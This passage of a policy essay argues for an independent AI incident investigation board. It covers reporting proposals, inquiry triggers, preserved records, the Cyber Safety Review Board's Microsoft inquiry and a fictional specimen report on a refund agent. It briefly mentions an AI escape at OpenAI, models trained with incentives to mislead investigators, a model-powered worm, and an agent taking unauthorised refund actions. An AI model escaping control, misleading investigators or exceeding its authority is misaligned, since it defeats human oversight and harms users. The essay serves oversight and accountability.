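GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover escapes like the one at OpenAI. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them. GovAI points out that the EU's rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons.

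In the CSET paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) also call for an independent agency to look for root causes. They would combine compulsory, voluntary and public reports under one set of definitions. Common definitions matter because, when American states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, researchers could not combine the results.

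New York's new law covers AI models that were expensive to train. Matias and Zhang (2026) responded to it for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that the risk of an AI agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it than on its training cost. When anyone can download a model, its developer may never learn what it did, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole chain of suppliers and users.

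| Proposal | Would improve event reports | Could reach structural causes |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Near misses; incidents during internal use; preserved data | Independent investigations and checks on fixes |
| Dixon and Frase | Common definitions; public reports; automatic recorders | An agency that looks for root causes |
| Matias and Zhang | Reports from the whole supply chain; cheaper filing | Standards for analysing incidents and handling conflicts of interest |
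| Wei and Heim | Clearer thresholds; separate channels for staff, users and companies | Only indirectly, through protected reports from staff |

Wei and Heim deliberately leave safety culture out of their study. The other three proposals could lead an investigator to a company's management, but GovAI and CSET reserve investigations for serious events, so a long run of minor ones would not start an inquiry.

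### Four ways to start an inquiry

A structural inquiry needs triggers that work even when nothing dramatic has happened. The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

| Trigger | Possible rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| One grave event | A death, or an agent breaking into another company's systems | GovAI; Dixon and Frase |
| A recurring cause | Five reports in a year from one company with the same organisational cause | Inferred from the nuclear regulator's counts of findings |
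| A statistical signal | One product or group has at least twice the expected share of reports | Inferred from drug safety monitoring |
| A credible warning | An employee supplies documents, or two employees independently describe the same problem | Inferred from Robodebt, where staff knew of the flaw first |

A board could not fully investigate everything that met these rules. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm. A trigger could therefore open a preliminary inquiry of about 30 days, after which the board would either continue or publish its reasons for stopping.

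Companies would also learn to avoid the triggers. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and Wei and Heim describe research that found companies did not report such thefts even when the thieves also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Questions on AI incident forms should therefore be factual where possible. "How many days of testing did you plan, and how many did you do?" is harder to evade than "Was commercial pressure a cause?" Penalties should apply to concealing incidents, never to reporting many of them.

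### The records an investigator would need

GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. Judging from earlier cases, developers would need to preserve more than logs and model versions for investigators to understand managers' decisions.

| Record | Question it would help answer | Case that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Release calendar, planned and actual | Did checks shrink as a date approached? | Robodebt's rushed budget timetable |
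| Objections, both accepted and overruled | Did managers listen less when a delay was costly? | Testers' unease about GPT-4o |
| Staffing and rotas | Were enough people watching? | OpenAI's three weekend alerts |
| Targets | What would a manager have missed by waiting? | Uber's target for passenger comfort |
| Pay | Who would have lost money from a delay? | OpenAI's silence about how it rewards staff |
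| Board papers | Did directors see the risk, or only the date? | BP's reliance on injury rates |

An order to preserve records achieves nothing if nobody wrote them. Wei and Heim warn that firms sometimes deliberately document less because they fear lawsuits. One remedy would be to require a one-page record for each release, listing the planned and actual length of testing, any objections, and who approved the release.

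Incident reports would code causes at four levels: the system, the people working with it, the company's management, and the market or regulator. At each level, the reporter would choose between "documented", "alleged", "examined but not found" and "not examined", which would show where nobody had looked. Companies would also report the usage and monitoring figures that analysts need to calculate incident rates.

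Each year, the board would compare companies on one suspected cause, such as bonuses tied to launch dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which several leading developers already share information about exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but not about how the companies are run. Competitors that swapped release calendars might also face antitrust trouble. A public board could collect the calendars from each company separately and publish only the comparison.

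### Investigative powers and protections

METR could investigate OpenAI only because the company invited it, and OpenAI controlled what METR saw. A structural investigator needs the power to demand documents. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme and even had NASA run it, but participation was voluntary and only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim.

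**Preservation** of evidence has to start before an investigator arrives. A bill described by Representative Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* would make companies keep forensic records, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and telemetry (automatic measurements of its activity). Those records would have helped METR, but they would not show why staff let a test run continue. A preservation order should therefore cover messages, rotas and approvals as well. For open models, it should also apply to whoever runs them. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that a freely available model could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and no developer would have logs of the worm's activity.

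**Testimony** is harder to obtain than documents. California's law protects employees who report problems, but New York's does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Aviation has an advantage because unions help run some of its reporting programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions. Legal protection could partly make up for their absence. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

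**Separation from liability** would encourage companies to cooperate. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or order changes. Lawyers suing for damages cannot use its conclusions, but they can generally use the facts its investigators record. The same distinction seems right for AI. A user harmed by a chatbot should be able to prove in court that a company skipped a test, but the board's opinion about why should stay out of the case. Prosecutors and regulators could run their own inquiries.

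An **independent** investigation can still include the company. The NTSB lets companies contribute technical knowledge, and Wei and Heim say that companies are more willing to take part because they get access to information about the accident. But the agency sets the terms, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash after the company released information early. An AI board would also need its own analysts and software. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and METR had to rely on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts.

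The board would publish each report with the company's reply. It would decide what to remove for security or confidentiality, and list each removal with a reason.

### A board that investigated Microsoft

The United States had a somewhat similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It brought together government officials and outside experts, many of them from the industry. It had no power to subpoena evidence.

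In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior American officials. They had forged their access with a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The board's April 2024 report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

Much of the evidence was specific. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic system to replace keys or to warn staff about old ones. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft also left an explanation of the theft on its website for months after realising that it had no evidence to support that explanation. The board never learned how the hackers had got the key, because Microsoft did not know.

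The board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies, which the investigators at Uber and OpenAI could not do, and found that those companies had protections Microsoft lacked. "Security culture" is still a vague cause, as "safety culture" was at Uber, but the recommendations were more concrete. The board wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a dated plan for reform and consider pausing new features until security had improved. Microsoft soon announced that it would tie part of its executives' pay to security goals. That changes their incentives, but it doesn't show that the company's products became safer.

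In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked American telephone companies. A dismissed member said it had taken a few years to settle how the board should investigate, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department ended its separate AI Safety and Security Board that March, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

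An executive order created the review board. Having Congress create the next one would help, but it would not be enough. According to a letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), members of committees required by Congress also lost their places. A new board would need fixed terms for its members, its own budget and legal limits on why a president could remove them. The NTSB has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Even so, President Trump removed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

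Some pending bills would supply parts of this design:

- A bipartisan bill covered by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, would set up a new board.
- Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an AI Risk Board within NIST. Its duties would be to develop tests and best practices, including how much developers should spend on safety research, but not to investigate incidents.
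- Representative Jay Obernolte's draft *Great American AI Act* (2026) would have licensed auditors assess a developer's "governance policies and practices". An auditor could then find a structural problem before any incident, though only at the larger developers that such bills cover.

### A specimen report

Suppose a company called Quillon sells an AI agent that handles orders and refunds for online shops. It releases a new version every month, and each version carries out about a million tasks. In 2027 it has twelve incidents in which the agent does something a shop has not authorised, such as refunding an order twice. The largest loss is $900, and staff reverse every error within two days. No AI law requires a report.

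However, Quillon's forms showed that it had cut short a planned review before nine of the twelve incidents. This exceeded the limit of five and triggered an inquiry. An outline of the board's fictional report follows.

#### The pattern and the rate

Quillon planned ten working days of review for every version. It cut this to three days for the March, June, September and December versions.

| Versions | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per million tasks |
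|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarter-end versions, short review | 4 million | 9 | 2.25 |
| Eight other versions, full review | 8 million | 3 | 0.38 |

The rate was six times as high after a short review. This ratio is very uncertain because there were so few incidents, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 34. But each of the four quarter-end versions had at least two incidents, and none of the others had more than one. If review length made no difference, the chance of those four being the worst would be 1 in 495.

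The same incidents had suggested the pattern, so the board looked for separate evidence. It asked testers to carry out the full review on all twelve versions without telling them which had caused trouble. The testers found the faults behind seven of the nine quarter-end incidents.

#### Rival explanations

Quillon had 3 incidents in 6 million tasks in 2026 and 12 in 12 million in 2027. Because use doubled, the rate of incidents only doubled while the count quadrupled, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in five. The annual figures are therefore weak evidence that anything got worse. They also cannot show why the incidents came at the end of each quarter.

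Quillon added a complaints button in May. Better detection may have raised the count in every later month, but it would not have raised it only in June, September and December.

The work may be harder at the end of a quarter because shops may issue more complicated refunds then. In 2026, when every version had a full review, one of the three incidents fell in a quarter-end month, which is the expected share if those months were no riskier than others. Three incidents are too few to settle the matter, so the testers' results count for more.

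A shortage of reviewers probably does not explain the short reviews. Two of the six reviewers left in February, and Quillon did not replace them until October. But the company did not shorten the reviews in April, May, July or August, when it was short of reviewers, and it did shorten December's, after it had replaced them.

#### Evidence from inside the company

Reviewers objected in writing to three of the four short reviews, and the head of product overruled them each time. They also objected to two releases in other months, and the same manager delayed both, evidently willing to listen when there was no quarter-end date to meet.

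From January 2027, 30% of the manager's bonus depended on releasing a version by the last day of each quarter. But contracts with two large customers, also from January, promised new features by the same dates. The manager told the board that the contracts were the reason. Directors received a monthly list of release dates but never saw how long the reviews had taken.

#### Findings

| Finding | Level | Confidence | Main reason |
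|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews let faults through | System and staff | High | Blind repeat of the reviews |
| The manager shortened reviews to meet quarter-end dates | Management | High | Messages, and delays accepted in other months |
| Directors did not know | Management | Moderate | Their papers omitted it, but someone may have told them |
| The bonus led the manager to put the date first | Management | Low | The contracts would have had the same effect |
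| Competition forced Quillon to promise those dates | Market | Not established | The board examined only one company |

#### Remedy and test of success

Quillon's release software should refuse to publish a version until the review is complete. An executive whose pay does not depend on the release date could allow an exception, but would have to report it to the board. The chief executive is responsible for making this change before the next quarter ends. Quillon should also stop tying the bonus to the release date. Confidence in the finding behind this second change is low, but the change is cheap and easy to reverse. The board will ask other companies that sell similar agents how they pay their managers.

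The remedy passes if Quillon has no more than six incidents in its next 12 million tasks. If nothing had improved, Quillon would expect twelve incidents, and the remedy would have about a 5% chance of passing. If every version did as well as the fully reviewed ones did in 2027, Quillon would expect four or five, and the chance would be about 83%. Quillon must keep the complaints button, and the board will plant some faults to check that reviewers still look for them.

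Real evidence would rarely be this clear. Few companies release twelve comparable versions a year, and if a company had shortened every review, the board would have to compare it with other companies from the start.

### Objections

Small firms might struggle with the paperwork, a problem lawmakers usually address by setting thresholds. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, in which any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to report incidents. Only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit. Quillon might be exempt from both requirements if it built its agent on another company's model, even though the agent handles a million tasks a month. A threshold based on use would fit better. At two hours per form, Quillon's twelve reports would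 take 24 hours a year, and the board's staff would do most of the investigating. Duplication may be a bigger burden than any single form. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents across 22 federal agencies, so an AI board should accept reports that a company has already filed elsewhere. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, which a government should make before it applies the scheme to small firms.

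Companies will also want to protect **trade secrets**. Dixon and Frase expect this objection to automatic recorders. Some secrets deserve protection, such as a model's weights or an unpatched security flaw. In aviation, Congress bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings but allows it to publish transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise describe a decision without releasing the file behind it. A future launch date may be sensitive, but there seems to be little reason to hide how long last year's reviews took. If companies could decide for themselves what counted as secret, they would probably hide too much. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

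Employees may worry more about incriminating themselves. In the United States, a person can refuse to give evidence that might lead to their own prosecution, although a company cannot withhold its records on that ground. Prosecutors can overcome a refusal by granting immunity, which means that they cannot use the answers, or anything the answers lead to, against that witness. A board could ask for immunity for junior staff whose accounts it needs. But immunity can make a later prosecution harder, so the board should consult prosecutors first and rely on documents where it can. GovAI's proposed pilot of safe harbours for companies would need similar limits, so that protection for early and candid reports does not cover deliberate harm or false statements.

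A structural inquiry takes months, and urgent warnings cannot wait for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses the need to get usable information to the right people in time in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A reporting system can provide both if the warning comes first. American federal agencies must report cyber incidents within an hour, and Dixon and Frase explain that the guidelines moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process so that agencies could give notice sooner. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes the same order for Britain, with a quick response followed by a study of root causes. Investigators can also issue warnings before they finish, as the NTSB did in March 2025, when it made urgent recommendations about helicopter routes six weeks after the collision near Reagan National Airport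 and long before its final report.

The evidence for structural findings will probably vary in strength, as it does in the specimen, where the board is confident that short reviews caused harm, is much less sure about the bonus, and has no finding on competition. The board should match its demands to its confidence, asking for a permanent change where the evidence is strong and for a cheap trial or more data where it is weak. A company should not have to restructure itself because of a hunch. But managers already decide on bonuses and deadlines without proof that these are safe, so demanding certainty only from the investigator would leave every existing arrangement in place.

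Political misuse is the hardest problem. Officials could use a board with these powers to harass a company they disliked, or appoint members who would spare a company they favoured. After the 2025 dismissals, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that new committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. Published triggers would make both kinds of abuse easier to see, because outsiders could check which companies had met them and whether the board had acted. But no rule can guarantee that a government will keep a board whose findings it dislikes. The board could limit what would be lost if it were dissolved by publishing its methods and factual evidence every few months. If the Cyber Safety Review Board had done this, whoever next investigated Salt Typhoon would have had more than interview notes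 to start from.
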